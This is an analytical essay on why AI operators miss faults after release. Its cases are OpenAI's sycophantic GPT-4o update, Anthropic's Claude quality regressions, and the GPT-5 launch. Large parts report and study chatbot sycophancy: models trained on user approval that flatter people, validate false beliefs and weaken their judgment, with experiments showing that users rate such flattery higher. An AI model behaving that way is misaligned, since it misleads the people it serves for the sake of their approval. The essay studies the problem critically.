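OpenAI ran its A/B test on a small number of users, but a larger test would have been more misleading, because it would have measured approval more precisely when approval was the wrong thing to measure. Suppose one candidate earns a thumbs-up on 71% of rated answers because it is more useful, and another earns 72% because it flatters more. With 1,000 ratings of each, the flattering one scores higher about 69% of the time. With 100,000 ratings of each, it practically always does.

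Thumbs-ups and return visits are both proxies for whether ChatGPT helps people. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for many products, and it held in Bing's experiment with worse search results. But people may also come back to a chatbot because it praises them, so return visits can't reveal flattery in the same way. Because both measures erred in the same direction, they seemed to confirm each other.

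The test also shared a flaw with the training, because both relied on users' thumbs-ups. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers like those that earned a thumbs-up, and users had liked some of those answers because they were flattering. When staff reviewed how they had made HH, they concluded that they had given too much weight to the conversations users liked. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in a test whether or not the model has become more useful, so passing the test was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

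This feedback included more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to the report, early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning in internal tests, but one person who worked on the model told the Journal that the number of daily users rose by a "wow" amount.

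It isn't clear whether HH was among those versions. But when approval rises sharply and ability hardly changes, an operator has reason to check what people are approving of. It may be something harmless, such as clearer writing.

Another weakness is that few people rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines (2025)* studied 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks and found that they rated about 0.6% of its answers. ChatGPT's users may rate answers more or less often, but those who do are unlikely to be typical. OpenAI could correct for that by asking a random sample of users for ratings, but this wouldn't correct for flattery if most people like being flattered.

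### Experiments on whether people prefer flattery

Several experiments have tested this by randomly assigning people to AI systems and asking everyone for ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read written dilemmas, had similar results.

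In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", at about the same rate as people who had used the other version. Many users apparently don't notice the flattery, so they can't give lower ratings because of it.

The weakness of this research is that, according to the preprint, the second version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred approval to condemnation, which would not show how they compare flattery with a balanced answer.

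In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of a chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third it would have got if people had chosen at random. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

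A longer A/B test might not have caught the fault. OpenAI's first statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which might imply that users tire of flattery over time. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which participants with a chatbot talked to it every other day about personal matters. Throughout, those with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and they felt more understood, by a margin that grew. They were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Three weeks is still a short time, but an operator that had extended its test from two days to three weeks, and had kept asking users what they thought of the chatbot, would have become more confident in the sycophantic version.

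Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether more flattery always earns more approval. They gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions and measured how often it was right after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version, which had no special instructions, and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

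Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss political questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the default. People also found the accurate version less respectful. But the most sycophantic version did not score significantly higher than the default. This seems to conflict with the result for HH, which beat a version that was already sycophantic. With about 50 people per version, the study may have missed a preference that would show up across ChatGPT's much larger user base. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not just its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the accurate version's bluntness more than its disagreement.

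The comparison between the default and the most sycophantic version matters most to an operator. Under pressure, the default was right nearly seven times as often, yet users rated the two almost the same. The participants were discussing matters of opinion, so they had little chance to catch the model in a factual error, as in many real conversations.

Data from ordinary use point in the same direction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to pick out conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. For beliefs, it usually did so by validating what the person already thought. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which the user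 seemed to have adopted a false belief.

The share was well below average in conversations where people had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments, and many of those people expressed regret. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal harm that the user has noticed, but it is unlikely to reveal harm that the user mistakes for insight. These data are observational, and people who seek validation may also be more likely to click thumbs-up.

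Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad advice, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers contained about as much disempowering advice as the average answer. So training on human preferences need not increase flattery if other goals counterbalance it. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the new signals weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

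Some people would object to calling all of this harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI (2026)* collected Reddit users' comments on ChatGPT's flattery. Some said it made the chatbot's feedback worthless, but one defended it for helping a woman through a divorce. Validation helps some people some of the time. Approval shows fairly well how an answer feels to users, but it is a poor measure of whether the answer was true or the advice was good.

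### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its longer statement, OpenAI promised to treat faults of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of proxy measures or qualitative signals, even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to

- test for sycophancy before each launch
- give more weight to the testers' impressions
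- sometimes add an "alpha" stage for volunteers who want to give direct feedback
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The sycophancy test is probably the most valuable of these, since it checks for the fault without asking users whether they like the model. The alpha stage may help too, because a volunteer who knows the model is new can describe what is wrong with it. But volunteers are the kind of early adopters whose opinions misled Microsoft about Word. OpenAI's first statement also promised a choice of personalities, which would give users more control. If most people prefer the flattering version, though, as they did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, many of them will choose it.

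GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A team from Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems. Some users disliked GPT-5 enough that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a time. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4o's retirement date was 13 February 2026.

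Commercial pressure worked against the safer version of ChatGPT. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that this version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had caused the trouble in April. A reviewer for Vice thought that GPT-5.1, released in November, was chattier without being sycophantic, but that was a first impression, like those OpenAI's A/B testers might have given.

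Naveed and Fain's results are better evidence and less encouraging. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral. The figures don't transfer directly to ChatGPT because they come from a small model running outside it, but they suggest that OpenAI had reduced the problem without removing it.

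All this is about how the models behave. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would now hold back a version that users preferred if its testers objected to it, as it should have done in April.

### How much weight testers' impressions deserve

OpenAI should not always follow its testers' advice, because they are unrepresentative too. They are a small group of specialists who know the Model Spec well and notice changes in tone that most users would miss. Someone who has spent months with one version may find any new one slightly off. People also remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't, which can make testers seem more reliable than they are.

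Suppose that 5% of updates are harmful, and that testers object to 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 updates, testers would object to 30 harmful ones and 190 sound ones. An operator that halted the rollout whenever testers objected would be wrong in 86% of those cases.

Halting when testers object can still be the right policy. After an objection the probability of harm is about 14%, which justifies a halt if a missed harm is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. The good A/B result hardly lowers this probability when the suspected fault is flattery, because a flattering version is at least as likely to pass as a sound one. The same result would be reassuring if the suspected fault were slow answers, because users would notice them. False alarms would also have caused little delay in this case. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about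 a year, so testers who objected to a fifth of the sound ones would have delayed about one update a year.

The calculation depends on how often testers object to sound updates. If they object to half of them, the probability of harm after an objection is about 6%, and a missed harm would have to be almost 16 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting on the objection. An operator can estimate that rate by having testers write down their verdicts before they see any metrics, then comparing those verdicts with what happens after release, as Meta does with its automatic checks. It can also hide which version is new, so that testers don't object just because they expect a change.

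An operator can test a specific objection, which is better than simply obeying or ignoring it. If testers say that a model flatters people, engineers can give the old and new versions the same weak business plans and false claims, and count how often each one agrees. Naveed and Fain's accuracy test clearly distinguished their four versions, while users' ratings did not. If such a test flagged 80% of harmful updates and 10% of sound ones, an alarm would raise the probability of harm from 14% to about 56%. A pass would lower it to about 3%, which is less than before the testers objected.

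## Claude faults that early checks did not show, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Both times there were real faults, which were rare or appeared only in certain kinds of use. Anthropic's checks missed them at first, even though these checks were meant to measure the quality of Claude's work, unlike OpenAI's A/B test, which measured approval.

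The faults also looked like ordinary variation. Claude's output is partly random, so the same request can get a good answer one day and a poor one the next, and at any time some of its millions of users are unhappy. Willison points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models.

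| Fault | Began | Ended | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers |
| Stray characters | 25 August | 28 August for Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Word choice | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Claude sometimes lost the likeliest next word |

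The word-choice fault came from a shortcut for finding the most likely next words. Claude calculates how likely each possible next word is, then picks at random among the most likely. On one type of chip, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong words. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the fault until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault came and went depending on which operations had just run, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so a prompt that failed once might work on the next try.

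The routing fault caused the most confusion. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (pieces of words). From 5 August, its system mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load across servers, and this accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. While the fault lasted, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one request sent to the wrong servers.

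The fault affected less than 1% of requests for more than three weeks, until an unrelated change multiplied that share by up to 20. An operator that found the fault in mid-August and judged it too small to matter would have been wrong by the end of the month.

### How an average hides a fault

Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose the wrong servers spoiled half of them. A fault that hits 0.8% of requests would then lower the share of good answers by only 0.4 percentage points. If about half of all answers are good to begin with, the formula for the size of an A/B test gives 16 × 0.25/0.004², or 250,000 answers in each group, to detect the drop. In the worst hour, the drop would have been 8 points, and about 600 answers in each group would have been enough.

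A fault that barely shows in the overall figures can still reach a large share of regular users. If the fault had affected a random 0.8% of requests, someone who made 44 requests would have had about a 30% chance of meeting it at least once (1 − 0.992⁴⁴).

But the real routing was what Anthropic calls "sticky". Once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too. Suppose the same 44 requests belong to four conversations of 11, and the system chooses a server once for each conversation. At 0.8%, only about 3% of such users would meet the fault, but they would usually have 11 requests in a row go to the wrong server. At the peak rate of 16%, a user would have a 29% chance of meeting the fault in just two conversations. The last days of August probably account for much of the 30% figure for Claude Code users.

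Stickiness also explains why users' reports conflicted. Someone whose long conversation had landed on the wrong server could correctly report that Claude had become much worse, while a colleague doing the same work saw no change. An average mixes these results, so an operator would learn more from the share of users whose results had fallen sharply. Netflix similarly compares the longest delays as well as the typical one.

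Better still, engineers could have counted the misrouted requests directly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a random sample of 375 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whereas detecting the same fault through its effect on quality requires 250,000 answers per group. Nobody would have to judge an answer or read a conversation, but someone would have to think of checking the routing.

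### Why Anthropic was slow to find the 2025 faults

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs standard sets of test problems, its engineers try the model out, and a small canary group gets the change first. The test problems didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Anthropic also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live service, and a test that bypasses the live routing system can't find a routing fault.

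Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers couldn't see many of the failures they were trying to reproduce.

The faults also differed by platform. At its worst, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The pooled user reports pointed to no single cause. Sorting them by platform might have shown that customers who used Claude through Google had far fewer problems and so could serve as a rough control group.

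Fixing one fault could make it seem that the trouble was over. Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic told users that it had rolled back an update to Opus 4.1 that had worsened answers for 56.5 hours, ending on 28 August. The load-balancing change came the next day. Complaints about Claude surged, but Anthropic didn't at first connect them with what had seemed a standard adjustment. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log for users, the company announced on 9 September that it had resolved two faults, and added three days later that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

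### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The complaints in March and April 2026 were mostly about Claude Code, which reads, writes and runs code for programmers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic blamed three changes to the software around the models.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning setting | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits |
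| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Faster return to idle sessions |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Less wordy output |

The reasoning setting controls how long Claude thinks before it acts. At the "high" setting, it sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium.

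That is weak evidence that most people were content, because people tend to leave default settings alone. "Most tasks" is also an average, and a small overall loss can occur alongside a large one on long, difficult jobs, where extra thinking helps most. This was a mistaken trade-off more than a software fault, and Anthropic later called it the wrong one.

The deletion of old reasoning did involve a bug. Claude Code normally sends Claude's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so that Claude can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a temporary cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a long break the text leaves the cache, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. To save time, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an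 hour. Instead, it deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the cache useless for these sessions. Anthropic believes this is why some users were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected, a complaint that had seemed unrelated.

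The length limit was a standing instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic then introduced the limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider range of evaluations, removing lines from the standing instructions to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

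If engineers run enough evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance, and Anthropic does not say how many it ran or give a margin of error. Chance is less likely, though, because the same drop appeared in two models. Even if the evidence was modest, Anthropic was right to remove the limit at once, since a false alarm would only have made some answers wordier.

### Why staff and tests missed the 2026 faults

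Anthropic's employees use Claude Code, which makes them a natural first stage of a rollout. They report problems quickly, and the company can study their work more freely than its customers'. But many of them were using a version built for testing new features instead of the public version. Employees using the test version can't reveal a fault that exists only in the public one, no matter how many of them there are.

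An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's servers and a change in how Claude Code displayed Claude's reasoning both made the caching fault harder to reproduce. The display change suppressed the fault in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and a period of staff use. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause after the complaints began.

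Anthropic describes a session left idle for over an hour as a "corner case", an unusual situation that testers easily overlook. But Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones. If idle sessions are a small share of the total, an average across all sessions will make the fault look small, even though it would affect most of the working day for a programmer with Willison's habits.

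This fault also had a measurable effect. Requests from resumed sessions missed the cache repeatedly when they should have missed it once. Comparing cache-miss rates between sessions that had been idle and those that had not would probably have exposed the fault within hours, without anyone reading a conversation.

### How overlapping changes blur the cause

When two faults overlap, fixing one may seem to achieve little. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower reasoning setting and the caching fault were both making Claude Code worse. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April, but the caching fault continued for three more days. A programmer who returned to an old session on 8 April would have found Claude as forgetful as before and might well have concluded that the reasoning setting had nothing to do with the problem.

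The length-limit instruction raised a different problem because it arrived with a new model. Anyone who thought Opus 4.7 performed badly that week could not tell whether the model or the instruction was to blame, even by comparing that week with the one before, because both had changed.

An operator can avoid this by spacing changes out, but that slows every release. It can instead assign each change to users at random, independently of the other changes. Half the users with the length limit would then have the lower reasoning setting, as would half of those without it, so comparing the two groups would show the limit's average effect. With enough users, the operator can also check whether two changes do more harm together than separately. Anthropic says the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, so a test of that line alone might have missed the harm.

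### Complaints as evidence

In both years, users noticed the faults before the metrics showed them. In 2025, users began complaining in early August, weeks before Anthropic opened an investigation. In 2026, Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual complaints or reproduce the problems users described.

The complaints alone did not reveal the causes. Many users suspected that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude to save scarce computing power. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that recent outages and tighter usage limits had encouraged this theory. Anthropic denied it, and neither postmortem supports it. Still, the theory was not absurd, because all three 2026 changes reduced the amount of text Claude had to process or produce.

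Anthropic's first public explanation was incomplete. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told users that the company had lowered the default reasoning setting because people thought Claude was using too many tokens. This was true, but it didn't explain why Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, was getting sloppy work with the setting at its maximum. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users described feeling "gaslit". An operator that has found one cause should be slow to assume it explains every complaint, particularly when it can't have affected some of the people complaining.

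Outside measurements were no clearer. Nolan quotes the head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. But another company, Veracode, found security flaws in nearly the same share of tasks with Opus 4.7 (52%) as with the older Opus 4.1 (51%). The two firms were measuring different things, and Anthropic could not have learned from either result which change to reverse.

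Specific reports were much more useful. One user submitted the records of five bad sessions, and Cherny confirmed from them that the reasoning setting was high on every request. He also noticed that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets Claude decide how long to think, and suggested turning it off. Another user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had submitted the records tried it and still got poor results.

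So five records could rule out one cause and suggest another, but they could not establish the cause. They also avoided the privacy problem, because the user had chosen to share them. A complaint is most helpful if it includes the software version, the time and an example that engineers can rerun. An operator can collect most of this automatically when someone presses a feedback button, then check whether complaints are more common among users who received a particular change.

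### An independent audit of session logs

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), published in early April, gave the most detailed outside evidence. It analyzed a programmer's own records, 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions. Nolan and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attribute the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

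The audit measured Claude's behavior as a proxy for the quality of its code. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often. These proxies are sensible, since a programmer who edits a file without reading it is likely to break something.

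The audit's conclusion that a cut in Claude's reasoning was to blame is much less secure. Anthropic had begun to hide the reasoning, so the audit estimated its length from another field in the logs. Cherny, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the hiding affected only what users saw. He pointed instead to the introduction of adaptive thinking on 9 February and to the lower default setting in early March. The audit's author answered that the sessions had used maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If that was true throughout, neither change explains the results.

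The audit has other weaknesses. It covers one person's work on four projects, and Claude wrote the report. Most of January's logs were missing, leaving a baseline of two weeks. The user was also running many more sessions at once by early March. One measure counted phrases such as "good stopping point", with 173 cases after 8 March and none before. But the user had chosen each phrase after seeing Claude use it, so the count was bound to be higher in the later period.

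InfoQ thought the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit less well. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the first week of February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, over two weeks before the first of the three changes. By late March it had fallen only a little further, to about 2. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover less than a week of the caching fault and none of the length limit.

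The audit is good evidence that Claude behaved differently in this user's sessions, but not that the three faults caused the change. The early drop may come from a change in the work, because programmers usually read more at the start of a project than later. It may also have had a cause that Anthropic didn't find or didn't include in its postmortem.

### What Anthropic promised and what happened next

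After the 2025 faults, Anthropic mainly promised better measurement. It said it would use evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, run them continuously on the live service, and build tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy.

The 2026 promises were more about how Anthropic makes and releases changes. The company said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would test every change to the standing instructions on a broad set of evaluations for each model and examine the effect of each line. It would gradually release changes that might make Claude less intelligent, watching each one for a "soak period" before releasing it more widely.

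The commitment on staff versions addresses a clear cause of the failure. Gradual release would have limited the number of people harmed, but it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the faults sooner. If half of all answers are good, detecting a drop of 3 percentage points takes about 4,400 answers in each group. A short soak period might also include few sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Soak periods will work much better if engineers separately examine the kinds of use that a change is most likely to affect.

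Some evidence suggests that the first set of remedies helped. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that its servers and models were working properly, which it had been unable to do in August 2025. But the new faults were in Claude Code, which the better server checks didn't cover. Claude Code had also had a fault in January 2026, which the company introduced on the 26th and rolled back on the 28th, according to Thariq, a member of the team. That was far quicker than the month the routing fault lasted, but the January fault may have been easier to find.

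The 2025 postmortem prompted one outside group to start testing Claude Code every day, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the test uses 50 programming tasks a day. If Claude solves about half of them, one day's result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Pooling all 200 tasks from the four days of the length limit would have reduced the margin to about 7 points, still too wide to show a 3% drop. In the discussion that Thariq joined, a co-author of the well-known programming benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

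The evidence since April 2026 is thin. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who found the length instructions still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports that Claude Code's success rate with Opus 4.7 held at about 65% for a month and then fell to about 52%. He doesn't know why it fell. He also sells a service for switching easily between models. He treats the fall as real because it was statistically significant at the 5% level, but someone who runs such a test every day for 95 days should expect about five false alarms.

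## The return of GPT-4o after the GPT-5 launch, August 2025

Claude's users had correctly noticed a problem, though they were sometimes wrong about its cause. The complaints about GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, were harder to interpret because part of the new system broke on the first day and OpenAI had removed its older models at launch. About a day later, the company promised to bring back GPT-4o, the previous default.

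This was only a partial reversal. GPT-5 stayed the default, and only paying users got GPT-4o back.

### How the router worked

ChatGPT had previously offered a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Willison notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that the menu was notoriously confusing and that many people stayed with GPT-4o. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to choose a model for them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, it combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picked between them. The router took into account how complex the conversation was, whether the request needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which answers people preferred and when they switched models manually.

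OpenAI retired eight older models when it introduced the router. Each ChatGPT account lost them as soon as it received GPT-5, with no notice period. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers kept access to the older models through OpenAI's API, its interface for other software.

GPT-5 reached accounts gradually, and some people still didn't have it on the second day. But the stages followed each other so closely that Altman later spoke of upgrading "hundreds of millions of people in one day" (Fortune, 2025). Because OpenAI removed the older models as part of the launch, ordinary ChatGPT users with GPT-5 couldn't go back to GPT-4o or try the same question on both. If OpenAI had kept the older models in the menu for a month, it could have seen how many people went back to them, and anyone who ran into a first-day fault would have had an alternative.

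### What broke on the first day

On 8 August, Altman said that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't explain why, but presumably many hard questions went to the fast model.

Suppose a third of questions are hard. The fast model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, while the reasoning model answers 80% of the hard ones correctly. With a working router, GPT-5 gets 87% of all questions right. With a broken one that sends everything to the fast model, it gets 77%, and the success rate for someone who asks only hard questions falls from 80% to 50%. According to Fortune (2025), many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model, so they would naturally have blamed the model for the router's failure.

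Within days, OpenAI also adjusted how the router decided when to use the reasoning model and raised paying users' allowance of reasoning requests to 3,000 a week. It had cut that allowance sharply at launch, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that such changes make the early reactions hard to interpret, because people were describing a product that had already changed.

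OpenAI restored GPT-4o in stages. The dates below come from Willison, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* and Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*.

| Date | What happened | Who could use GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 began to replace the older models | Only accounts still waiting for GPT-5 |
| 8 August | Altman promised to restore GPT-4o | No change yet |
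| 9–10 August | GPT-4o returned behind a "show legacy models" setting | Plus subscribers who turned the setting on |
| 12 August | GPT-4o returned to the normal menu | All paying users |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o | Business and education customers, inside custom chatbots, until 3 April |

### What the complaints were evidence of

OpenAI had good reason to repair the broken router quickly, disregard most first-day opinions of GPT-5's intelligence, and collect new ones after the repair. The fault did not justify restoring GPT-4o, because it was temporary and unrelated to what GPT-5 could do when the router worked.

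Even if GPT-5 was better on average, other users had lost something that fixing it would not restore. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people whose working routines had broken and others who felt bereaved. One Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Willison quotes a Reddit commenter who accepted that GPT-5 was better at coding and complex reasoning but relied on GPT-4o for creative work and role-play.

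*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion, and 6.3% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Because the posts all came from the campaign, they show what kinds of loss people felt but not how many ChatGPT users felt them.

This signal did support bringing GPT-4o back, at least for a while. On 15 August OpenAI also tried to make GPT-5 more like GPT-4o by giving it a warmer manner, with small acknowledgements such as "Great start", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The change might satisfy users who found GPT-5 cold, but it would do little for those who missed GPT-4o itself.

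It was much less clear how many people had suffered such a loss, because people with the strongest feelings are the most likely to post. If 1% of a million users badly miss the old model and one in 100 of them posts about it, there will be 100 complaints. If 20% mildly prefer the new model and one in 10,000 of them posts, there will be 20 posts of praise. Complaints would then outnumber praise five to one, although users who prefer the new model outnumber those who miss the old one twenty to one. Reading more posts doesn't remove this vocal-minority bias.

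Written reviews of other software are probably skewed in a similar way. *Public Perception of the German COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App Corona-Warn-App* (2021) found that only about 0.7% of the app's downloaders rated it, and about half of those wrote a review. One star was the most common rating among the written reviews. Reddit posts about chatbots tend to be negative even without a botched launch. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified posts from 20 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2025 and found that 38% were negative and 20% positive. An operator should therefore compare the mood after a launch with the usual mood. Rahimzadeh and colleagues made such comparisons and describe a backlash around GPT-5, then a recovery around its successor, GPT-5.1, so the outcry was probably more than the usual complaints.

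One Reddit complaint got 10,000 upvotes, or about one for every 70,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. OpenAI could have learned more by asking a random sample of users whether they wanted GPT-4o back and what they had used it for.

### Usage figures that pointed the other way

While people protested, OpenAI's usage figures looked excellent. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports Sam Altman's claim that revenue from the API roughly doubled in 48 hours. But API customers still had the old models, and many of them were building software, so the increase was poor evidence of how people felt about losing GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, Altman also said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high of users every day. That count would include people who were curious about the launch or logging in to see whether GPT-4o was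 back.

In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman also reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Few people had used the old menu to find the stronger models, but the increase isn't evidence that they liked the change, because the router had made the choice for many of them.

### Whether OpenAI should have restored GPT-4o

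The decision to bring back GPT-4o can easily look like an overreaction. OpenAI made it about a day after launch, based on public posts, while a temporary fault was distorting opinion. Altman told the reporters at dinner that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds) with a model. Waiting a week would have let the effects of the fault fade and given OpenAI time to survey its users.

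Restoring GPT-4o had few downsides. Nobody had to give up GPT-5, and OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o again later, so a false alarm would mainly have meant using some extra computing power and having a longer menu. For someone in the middle of a project, or in the habit of confiding in GPT-4o, a week without it might have mattered a great deal, though this would hardly show in an average over 700 million people. Restoring the option also let OpenAI measure how many people would choose GPT-4o once they had GPT-5, which the posts couldn't show. Altman said that OpenAI would watch this.

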